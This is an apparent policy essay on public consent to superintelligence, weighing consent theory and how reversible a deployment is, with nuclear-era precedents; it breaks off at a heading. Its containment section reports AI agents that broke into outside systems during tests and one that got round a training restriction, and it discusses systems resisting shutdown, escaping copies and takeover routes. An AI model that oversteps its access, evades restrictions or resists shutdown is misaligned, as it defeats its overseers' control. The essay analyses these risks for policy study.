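# Irreversible technological transitions and consent on behalf of future generations

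## What the public is being asked to approve, and what would count as consent

A technological transition is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if the people who want to undo it lack the means. It affects people who took no part in the choice, including people born long after it. Political thinkers have disagreed since at least the eighteenth century about whether one generation may bind the next, at first over constitutions and public debt and more recently over nuclear waste and the climate. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence. Several AI companies say they intend to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some campaigners and legislators answer that nobody should build one without the public's approval. But if nobody could switch such a system off or reverse its effects, that approval would also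 bind future people, who do not yet exist and so cannot be asked.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public approval is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published in October 2025 (Alvy, 2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". The Statement's page shows an undated count of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

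*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. They do not all seem to agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, and his description does not mention the public. Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thinks superintelligent machines are immoral and unnecessary, and it is hard to see how any amount of public support would change his mind.

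The release came with a US national poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The 64% figure is relevant to the safety condition, but none of the three figures shows how much support would count as strong buy-in. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed, based on the 5%, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That claim counts everyone who didn't endorse the status quo as an opponent, presumably including the undecided.

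Besides leaving the size of the majority open, the institute did not say whether it meant buy-in from Americans or from every country, or how anyone would measure it, though an opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature can easily give different answers. It also did not say how long support had to last. On a literal reading, one month of favorable polls would satisfy the public condition, and building could then go ahead whatever people thought later. Nor did the institute give the public a way to withdraw its approval. These gaps are unsurprising in a sentence written for signatories as different as Bannon and Prince Harry, but anyone who has to draft or judge an approval needs the answers.

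### Two permanent bans and a president's encouragement

In September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bans that contain no condition about public approval. Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced the American plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The legislation would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. A separate pause would cover advanced systems, generally those that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

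Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor might argue that this describes products already on sale. Their release on the bill's formal introduction, available as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the ban to AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

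The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, on 8 September. ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, drafted the text for him. It covers any system, regardless of intelligence, that could seriously damage the country's security by overpowering or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed one would face up to life in prison, and intending some benefit would be no defence. The ban would bind the Crown, so the state could not build one either. No clause allows ministers to license such a system or the public to approve one.

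A "permanent" ban could be repealed in either country. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that Congress could reverse the American ban by legislating again, and the same holds for Parliament. People who came to regret a ban could therefore repeal it, though they would still bear any losses from the delay, whereas they may have no way to undo the creation of a superintelligent system.

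President Trump wants neither a ban nor a condition. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to Common Dreams. His meaning is less clear, because he also announced in the speech that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the technical sense of the word. The renaming has gone ahead at least in part. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the name of the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. American voters could now reasonably think that a ballot question about superintelligence was about chatbots.

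The American bills were still in committee in November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and had gone no further by December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the next one convenes in January. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said the proposal was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but Trump can still veto a ban. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, so no one has to ask for the public's consent before releasing one.

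The British government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it, though it was exploring narrower measures, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A week later, Stan (2026) described in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Sobel counts over 125 parliamentarians in a coalition he has joined, but they support ControlAI's call for binding regulation, which is a looser commitment than a ban. His is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that these very rarely become law. Burnham has since grown more alarmed but still doesn't support a ban. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need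 to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to adopt. One is that governments and the public should hear about the risks, but none involves asking the public for permission.

### Consent and authorization

Consent is a person's permission for an act that affects them and would otherwise wrong them. The same cut can be surgery or assault, depending on whether the patient agreed to it. The usual conditions for consent come from medicine, and they require it to be competent, free, informed and revocable. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out these conditions in what is now called the Nuremberg Code. Under the code, the subject of an experiment must have the legal capacity to consent, a free choice and enough knowledge to understand what will happen, and must be free to end the experiment.

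A public could give informed consent to superintelligence if it were told honestly how much is unknown, even though the people closest to the work do not know what such a system would do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the American bill, says that it could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug do not know what it will do either, but their consent counts if the doctors have been honest about how much is unknown.

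Whether voters would be free is harder to judge. Someone who hears that a rival country will build the system anyway can still vote no, but that vote would no longer achieve what they wanted. The industry's own products may also partly shape voters' opinions. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at the South African outlet Daily Maverick, worries that AI systems can nudge citizens towards a view without anyone being able to trace the nudge to its source.

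Revocability looks like the condition that an irreversible act must fail, and I would expect many readers to stop there.

Irreversibility does not by itself make consent invalid. A living kidney donor cannot take the kidney back after the operation, but her consent is still valid if she could refuse until the surgeon began. She cannot, however, give away someone else's kidney.

Authorization is a collective decision, by ballot or statute, that permits an act on behalf of everyone in a political community. It binds the people who voted no, even though they have not consented. Democracies accept this for taxes, roads and even wars, usually on the grounds that everyone had an equal say and the losers can try again at the next election. A ballot can therefore properly authorize an act to which a large minority has not consented. It also decides only the question put to voters. In the November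 midterms, American communities voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Landes warns against reading these results as a verdict on superintelligence, because the voters' main worries were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

When nobody has asked the public, defenders of a decision often appeal to tacit consent, a weaker substitute for actual consent. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying on it. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), counted silence as consent only when people know that their consent is at issue, have a reasonable time and an easy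 way to object, and would not suffer severe harm for objecting. By that test, people who use chatbots have not tacitly agreed to superintelligence, since no company told them that using the product would count as agreement.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that someone would have agreed if asked under suitable conditions. It is natural to argue this way about future people, on the grounds that they would surely have wanted the cures. Ronald Dworkin gave the standard objection in 1973. Suppose an owner would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, not knowing its value. On Tuesday she learns what it is worth. Nobody may force her to sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday. Her hypothetical agreement may be evidence that the bargain once looked reasonable to her, but it does not bind her. Proxy consent, unlike hypothetical consent, is actually given, by one person on behalf of another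 who cannot consent, as when a parent consents to a child's operation. It requires someone with the standing to give it.

### Those without a vote, and those who decide now

Even with full turnout, a referendum would exclude many of the people it affects. Children, who will live longest with the result, cannot vote. Neither can people in other countries, though the system's effects would not stop at the border. The two bills also reflect the limits of national action, since each would oblige its government to seek a worldwide ban and the British draft does not cover work done wholly abroad. No extension of the vote could include future people, who may come to outnumber everyone now alive.

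Critics of the industry say that a much smaller group is already deciding. Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of technology companies, said in a podcast quoted by Sidley that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris also says that the heads of the leading laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20%, though this is only his account of their beliefs. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, also complains that developers have not asked humanity whether this is acceptable. He adds, "We did," but the poll in the institute's release covered only Americans. Some developers share part of this unease. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns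 Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He called for the industry to behave differently but did not propose a vote.

An elected government has a better claim than a company's board to decide about AI for its own citizens, because they can vote it out. This supports Burnham's view that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but such a government has a weaker claim to decide for people who cannot vote in its elections. Trump's government is elected too, and it wants to encourage what Burnham wants to restrain, so a resident of Leeds may have to live with a policy set by a government that only Americans could elect. People born in 2090 may also have to live with decisions made in 2026 by governments they had no chance to remove.

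Critics could also accuse the campaigners of acting without consent, because nobody has asked eight billion people whether they would forgo the benefits superintelligence might bring. On the definition above, though, an act needs someone's consent only if it would otherwise wrong them, and people who decline to invent a cure do not normally wrong the patients. It is less clear whether forbidding others to invent the cure wrongs them.

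### The example vote

Sidley wants a vote on the matter but admits that he has no idea what the ballot would ask. A simple example is enough to test the arguments. Suppose that a democracy holds a referendum on whether to allow superintelligence, as defined above, to be built. The campaign is fair, the count is honest, and 60% of voters approve. Parliament then passes an act that permits one developer to build and deploy a superintelligent system. The act sets no end date and gives nobody the power to withdraw the permission.

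If the country has 60 million residents, 45 million of them registered to vote, and turnout is 70%, that majority is 18.9 million people. They make up 31.5% of the residents and about 0.24% of the eight billion people alive. Ordinary elections often produce shares like the 31.5%, and nobody considers a budget void for that reason. The example vote is unusual because the permission may be impossible to take back and most of the people it affects live elsewhere or later, so the case against it has to rest on those differences.

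The first question is how much of the deployment anyone could undo, and earlier technological changes that no public approved offer some evidence about that. If nearly all of it could be undone, the example vote is an ordinary vote with high stakes. If much of it could not, the next question is what the country would gain by waiting a few years to learn more before it chose. Only then does it make sense to ask whether people not yet born can object when the decision also affects who is born, who could consent for them, if anyone could, and how far a majority may bind its successors in any case. A superintelligent system might also change what people value, in which case the approval of those who grow up with it would be doubtful evidence that the voters chose well. The remaining questions are about drafting: how a later public could withdraw the permission after deployment, and how to write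 one that lapses unless that public renews it.

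## Finding out how much of a deployment could be undone

Voters in the example referendum would want to know whether anyone could undo what they were approving. The answer depends partly on what "irreversible" means. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word in writing about the environment. The cooling of coffee is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense because cold coffee does not reheat itself. Nerve damage is irreversible in the medical sense if no treatment will restore the nerve. An economist may call spending irreversible if a firm cannot get the money back, as with last year's advertising budget.

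When making a decision about superintelligence, it helps to ask who could reverse an effect and what they would have to give up to do it. Some effects, such as deaths, are physically impossible to reverse. A government could reverse others, but only by making sacrifices that no government would accept. Still others are possible, even easy, to reverse, but not for the people who want them reversed.

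### Impossible, too expensive, or in someone else's hands

Fewer changes are physically impossible to undo than it might seem. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that people can often restore developed land, and even lost forests, if someone pays enough. He therefore suggests that reversibility is a matter of cost, with no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that a loss can be irreparable even when a remedy exists, if the remedy falls short or outsiders cannot tell whether it does. For example, a government that compensates translators for losing their profession may never find out whether the money made up for the loss.

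Sunstein also warns against making too much of the word "irreversible". Time runs one way, so every act is irreversible in a trivial sense. Even a permanent loss, such as losing a wisdom tooth, calls for special precautions only if it is serious. Both acting and waiting can also lead to irreversible losses. Deploying a superintelligent system could cause an irreversible disaster, but delaying it could mean that people die of diseases it would have cured.

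Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, call a change irreversible for a particular party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party cannot get the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable or creates something that has no equivalent. Tanzania's government, for example, leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The leases will end within the country's lifetime, but not within the lifetimes of the smallholder farmers who used the land. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together could not undo it, and locally irreversible if some group could not but others could.

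Anyone who calls an effect irreversible should therefore name a period as well as a party. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 scientific articles that relied on one or both concepts, three quarters of which offered no definition. In some articles, irreversibility meant a final event such as an extinction, and in others it meant a change that nobody could reverse within a period that matters to people. Two influential climate studies distinguish a political horizon of some decades from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If the effects of the example vote took 60 years to reverse, they would be brief on the ethical horizon but would last for the rest of most voters' lives.

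### The stages, from a switch to extinction

The philosopher Jan Peter Bergen, writing about nuclear waste in *Reversible Experiments* (2015), sets two conditions for a reversible technology. People must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and they must be able to undo its bad results. A developer could switch off a system in an afternoon, meeting the first condition, but fail the second by leaving behind everything the system had already done.

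The table lists the possible results of a deployment from easiest to hardest to reverse. The times are rough estimates because nobody has yet had to reverse the deployment of a superintelligent system. "Weights" are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Stage | What reversal would take | Who could do it | How long it would take |
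|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs only on the developer's servers | Cutting off access and deleting the weights | The developer, or a government that can compel it | Hours or days |
| Published weights | Stopping everyone who has a copy from running it | Many governments together, mainly by controlling large computers | Years, and some copies would survive |
| Knowledge spread to rivals | Worldwide limits on chips and training | The states that make and house advanced chips | Years to set up, then indefinite enforcement |
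| Copies running outside the developer's control | Finding and erasing every copy, possibly against resistance | States, cloud companies and network operators together, if anyone | Unknown |
| Economic and administrative dependence | Retraining people and rebuilding the old ways of working | Governments and employers, at great expense | Ten years to a generation |
| Shift of political power | Taking power from those who have gained it | Those who hold it, or a successful revolt | Decades, if ever |
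| Lock-in | A shock from outside, or a change of course by whoever or whatever rules | Nobody who wants the change | Possibly millions of years |
| Extinction | Nothing would suffice | Nobody | Never |

The stages are ordered by how hard they are to reverse. Sunstein's point about seriousness implies that this is different from how much harm they do. Publishing the weights of a weak model cannot be undone, but it may do no damage. A deployment also doesn't have to go through the stages in order. A developer could publish the weights on the day of release, or a country could come to depend on AI without any copy leaving the developer's control.

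### Servers, weights and rivals

As long as a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off users' access to it. Developers already withdraw models and pause training, but these measures would work on a superintelligent system only if it did not prevent its operators from using them, for instance by persuading the operators that a shutdown would be a mistake.

Cutting off access to a system does not undo what it has already produced. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives the example of a 500-million-dollar trade triggered by one keystroke. The act is entirely digital, but it affects markets and contracts, and deleting the program afterwards would not cancel those effects. A superintelligent system might also have published scientific discoveries or weapon designs before anyone withdrew it.

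A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. People who have the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The best remaining means of control is hardware. A very large model needs a data centre, which governments can find and inspect more easily than a file on a laptop, so they might be able to stop most people from using a model they could not recall.

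Control over hardware becomes less effective with time, because training a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls by roughly a factor of three annually. If that rate held for five years, a rival could match the original model with about one 240th of the computing power. The rival would also know that a model of that ability could be built, and might have hired some of the people who built the first one. No single country could reverse this spread of knowledge, but all the countries that make or house advanced chips might contain it together. In Pols and Romijn's terms, that makes it locally irreversible. The example vote permits one developer in one country, and its drafters could not forbid a laboratory abroad from copying the result.

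### What the 2026 incidents show about containment

A copy running outside the developer's control would be harder to deal with than published weights, because the system might act to keep itself running. Someone would have to find every copy, and any they missed could produce more. Several incidents in 2026 offer evidence about how soon developers would notice a problem.

From 11 to 13 July, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and counted about 700 participants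 among some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Harmful software from one of those models had run on 15 systems. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, an OpenAI agent got round a restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and the company stopped the run.

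Getting into an outside system is a much smaller step than setting up a lasting copy there, which would need suitable chips and a way to pay for them or hide their use. The July agents were also taking a test that involved hacking, though not hacking Hugging Face, so the episode is weak evidence of what a system would do unprompted. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew.

The delays are more worrying. OpenAI identified the culprits a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face went public. More than three months may have passed between the earliest of Anthropic's breaches and their disclosure. A system trying to spread would have had all that time to do it. These developers were well funded and were watching systems much weaker than superintelligence. A plan that relies on catching an escaped copy early assumes they would do better with a more capable system.

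### Dependence and gradual disempowerment

A country can also lose the ability to go back without any security failure. Bergen explains this using what economists call micro-irreversibilities, individual decisions that would each cost something to undo. Suppose a tax office hands its assessments to a superintelligent system. It stops training assessors, experienced assessors retire, the records move into a format designed for the system, and parliament amends the law so that nobody has to sign each assessment. Each change would cost little to reverse, but reversing one is pointless without reversing the others. Meanwhile, the system improves with use and other offices adopt it to stay compatible, so the office has more reason to continue each year. Bergen calls the result lock-in, but uses the term in a milder sense than this report does, because a determined government could still pay to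 reverse the changes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that such dependence could deprive people of influence even if no AI system ever rebelled and nobody wanted people to lose control. In its account, economies and governments serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats everyone risks strikes, an empty treasury and mutiny. If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that do not, and states can tax AI companies instead of wages. People would still have the vote, but they would have less to bargain with, while the owners of the AI systems would have more money to spend on influencing laws and public opinion. The laws could then speed up the replacement of workers.

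*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this as an unintended risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. In its scenario, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. Such a process would be hard to reverse because there would be no single machine to switch off and no obvious date for a second vote. By the time most people wanted to go back, they would have lost much of the bargaining power they needed to insist on it.

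*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt the process and give people time to rebuild what they had lost. This is a good reason to distrust any confident timetable, but it is a weaker objection to the mechanism, because Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on a single great advance in AI, and systems that had stopped improving could go on replacing workers for years.

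Another objection is that people may not need to work to keep their influence. Pensioners mostly do not work, yet governments court them because they vote in large numbers. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies, or received a generous public income, could be in the same position. However, pensioners live in countries whose governments still need the working population, which includes the pensioners' children. No state has yet had to respect the votes of a public whose labour, taxes and military service it could do without. The argument probably depends mainly on whether a state in that position would respect them.

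Li argues that some tasks will stay with people however good the models become, because law and professional practice require a named person to answer for the outcome, as when a doctor signs a diagnosis. If he is right, people in hospitals, courts and ministries would keep using their judgement, and so keep some of the skill needed to undo a deployment. But parliaments write many of those rules and can repeal them, as the imaginary tax office shows. A rule can also stay in force while officials sign whatever the system recommends.

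### Political power and lock-in

Power could also shift much faster, to the first people who control a superintelligent system. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this expectation the dominance doctrine. According to its proponents, once AI systems can do AI research, a small lead grows by itself until nobody can catch up, and the leader uses its advantage to build weapons that easily disarm its rivals. The losers could in principle reverse this by taking power back, but they would no longer have the means. Some people who fear such a concentration of power doubt that superintelligence is coming. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks the danger comes from the people who own the software.

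Past rulers who seized power eventually lost it, or their successors did, because dictators die, heirs think differently, officials lose faith and soldiers refuse orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove these causes. AI systems as capable as people could do the work of officials and soldiers, and they would not age. A regime could use digital storage with error correction to preserve a detailed record of its aims without loss, and check its AI systems against that record. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Those aims could be good ones, such as a list of human rights, but future people would still be unable to amend them.

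The argument assumes that developers will learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims they are given, and nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence. If developers never learn, they could not build a lasting regime of this kind, although a system pursuing aims that nobody chose might be just as permanent. Preserving a text is also easier than preserving its meaning. Li cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules have an "open texture", so their wording does not determine how they apply to new cases. Even if a constitution were stored perfectly for 10,000 years, someone would still have to interpret it in circumstances its founders never imagined. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that the regime could preserve and consult detailed models of the founders' minds, which would help only if the models answered new questions as the founders would have.

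The condition about the world's great powers is also hard to meet, because a regime would need either their agreement or the kind of victory the dominance doctrine predicts. Amadori and colleagues themselves note that a state that won such a race might not remain stable at home.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues more broadly that several developments could make the effects of early choices last, though many people assume that the effects of any one generation's choices fade over the centuries unless they lead to extinction. Besides AI-run institutions, he mentions very long lives, people's ability to alter their own minds or design their successors, and space settlements that would be easier to defend than to attack. On his account, no single regime has to rule everyone for an early event to make the future better or worse for a very long time.

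These mechanisms show only that early choices could last. Competition might push societies towards similar arrangements whatever their ancestors chose, in which case the example vote would mainly affect when the outcome arrived. Still, a voter can take lock-in seriously without thinking it likely. A small chance of binding people for a million years is a different kind of risk from a bad budget, because the country could not discover its mistake and reverse the decision.

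### The case that deployment is gradual and correctable

Many people in the industry think this scale overstates the danger, because companies release AI in steps and repair what goes wrong. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives the public and its institutions time to adapt, and lets developers learn from use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that does not depend on trusting the developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations adopt new technology only as fast as people can change their habits, rules and workflows, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If so, a hospital that had a bad experience with a system would have years to limit its use. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar group of views, the replacement doctrine, which expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning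 civilization. They reject this position, and one of them, Andrea Miotti, heads ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill.

MacAskill and Moorhouse challenge the assumption about time. They expect AI that can do research to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people think and parliaments meet at their usual pace. To illustrate this, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening within the ten years after 1925, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts only 31 hours. Their forecast depends on AI research effort growing far faster than human research effort ever has. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that laboratories can produce ideas much faster than the world can put them to use. Neither side can settle this from past experience, since no technology so far has been able to do its own research.

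Even if deployment is gradual, the case covers only some of the stages. It is persuasive about a model on the developer's servers, which the developer can correct every week. It is fairly persuasive about economic dependence, if someone monitors it and pays to maintain the old skills. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control made up entirely of gradual steps, each of which looked sensible at the time, so a slow pace is not enough protection by itself. The case does not cover published weights or knowledge that has reached rivals, because correcting the next version does not recall the last one. As for escaped copies, lock-in and extinction, its defenders mostly argue that they will not happen. They may be right, but if that forecast proved wrong, people could not undo the result.

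### Where the example vote falls

On the day after the example referendum, everything is still reversible, because nobody has built anything and parliament could still refuse to pass the act. Once the act is law and the system is running, the developer can switch it off within hours if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but the public cannot, because the act gives nobody the power to withdraw the permission. For the 18.9 million people who voted yes, and for everyone who did not, the deployment is locally irreversible from its first day unless a later parliament changes the law. Pols and Romijn recommend that policymakers treat a law without an expiry date like any other permanent change, even though a later government might repeal it.

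The act permits the developer to "build and deploy" a system but does not mention weights, and publishing the weights is one way of deploying it. After the vote, the company could therefore publish them without asking anyone, turning a deployment that takes hours to reverse into one that no country could fully reverse by itself. Voters who thought they were approving an online service would have no formal ground for complaint.

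Even if the developer never published anything and no copy escaped, the country would probably become more dependent on the system over the following years. If hospitals, schools and tax offices adopted it early, the last people trained in the older methods would retire within about 40 years, and going back to those methods would become expensive well before then. A person born in 2090 could inherit a deployment that the government was still legally free to end but could no longer afford to. Whether that person would also inherit a lock-in, or be born at all, would depend on whether the developer could control the system and on who controlled the developer, and the ballot covered neither question.

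## Comparing earlier technological changes that no public approved

Nobody has deployed a superintelligent system, so the best evidence about living with an irreversible decision comes from earlier technologies. For each one, it helps to ask who decided, what they knew, whether anyone affected could have refused, what proved permanent and what later generations think of it. Governments, companies and consumers made most of these changes without public approval. Heritable genome editing is an exception, because scientists said society should agree before anyone tried it.

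### The first nuclear test

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told a small group of colleagues that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. Further calculations persuaded Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread, and the project tested the first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

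The fullest version of the calculation appeared the year after the test in a classified report now known as LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke explain it in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, but hot air also loses energy as X-rays, so a fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the air lost it. Teller and his two co-authors divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose but stayed above one, even though they had deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily. Nobody had measured how easily it fused until the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge, who did not know why the government wanted the measurements, found that fusion was less likely than Teller had assumed. The public could not read LA-602 until 1979.

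Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks LA-602 ruled out the danger fairly conclusively, but he notes that it contains no estimate of the probability. Yet according to a 1959 article, Compton told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theory division at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Kent objects to scientists deciding by their own standards how much risk everyone else should bear.

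No outside scientist could check the work, and Ord adds that those who checked it wanted the bomb for their own country. Physicists of similar ability later made a serious mistake despite having more time and better data. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord argues that, with so much at stake, the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation should have been below 1%, and he doubts that it was.

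Compton had also avoided asking someone he expected to refuse. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. The reactor worked safely. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Compton did not tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Compton later explained that the only answer Hutchins "could have given would have been—No", and that this answer would have been wrong.

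The people who lived near the Trinity site had no say either. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked, so his officials would not postpone the test, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Detonating the bomb during that night's storm would have brought heavy contamination down on the surrounding area. The project's leaders waited for the weather to improve, though they worried that more residents would then be awake and might see the explosion. They did not warn the residents. Congress left New Mexico's residents out of its compensation scheme for people exposed to fallout until 2025, eighty years after the test.

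### The Franck Report and the use of the bomb

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory recommended that the US government demonstrate the atomic bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would want their country to use it first, since polls showed that the public opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war.

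This was close to a demand for authorization, but it covered only the use of the bomb, because others had decided to build it years earlier. *The Franck Report* also made its advice depend on diplomacy. If an international agreement seemed unlikely, it argued, the country had every reason to delay an arms race, which could mean keeping the bomb secret from the public for longer.

James Franck, the group's chair, took the document to Washington, where an aide to the Secretary of War falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. A panel of scientists that included Compton and Oppenheimer then rejected the proposal because its members thought no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 17 July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman to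 offer Japan clear terms before using the bomb. They sent it through Secretary of State James Byrnes, who opposed it, and Ord reports that it never reached the president. Outside the American government, only Britain had a formal right to refuse, because the Quebec Agreement of 1943 required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb. Britain consented on 4 July.

By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and 200,000 within five years, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60% as many. Defenders of the bombings argue that an invasion of Japan would have cost more lives. Ord accepts that many estimates supported this, but thinks an invasion seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender.

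Franck's group expected other countries to overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Governments have cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, so the buildup was partly reversible. But nine states now have such weapons, and no treaty could erase the knowledge of how to build them.

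### Fallout

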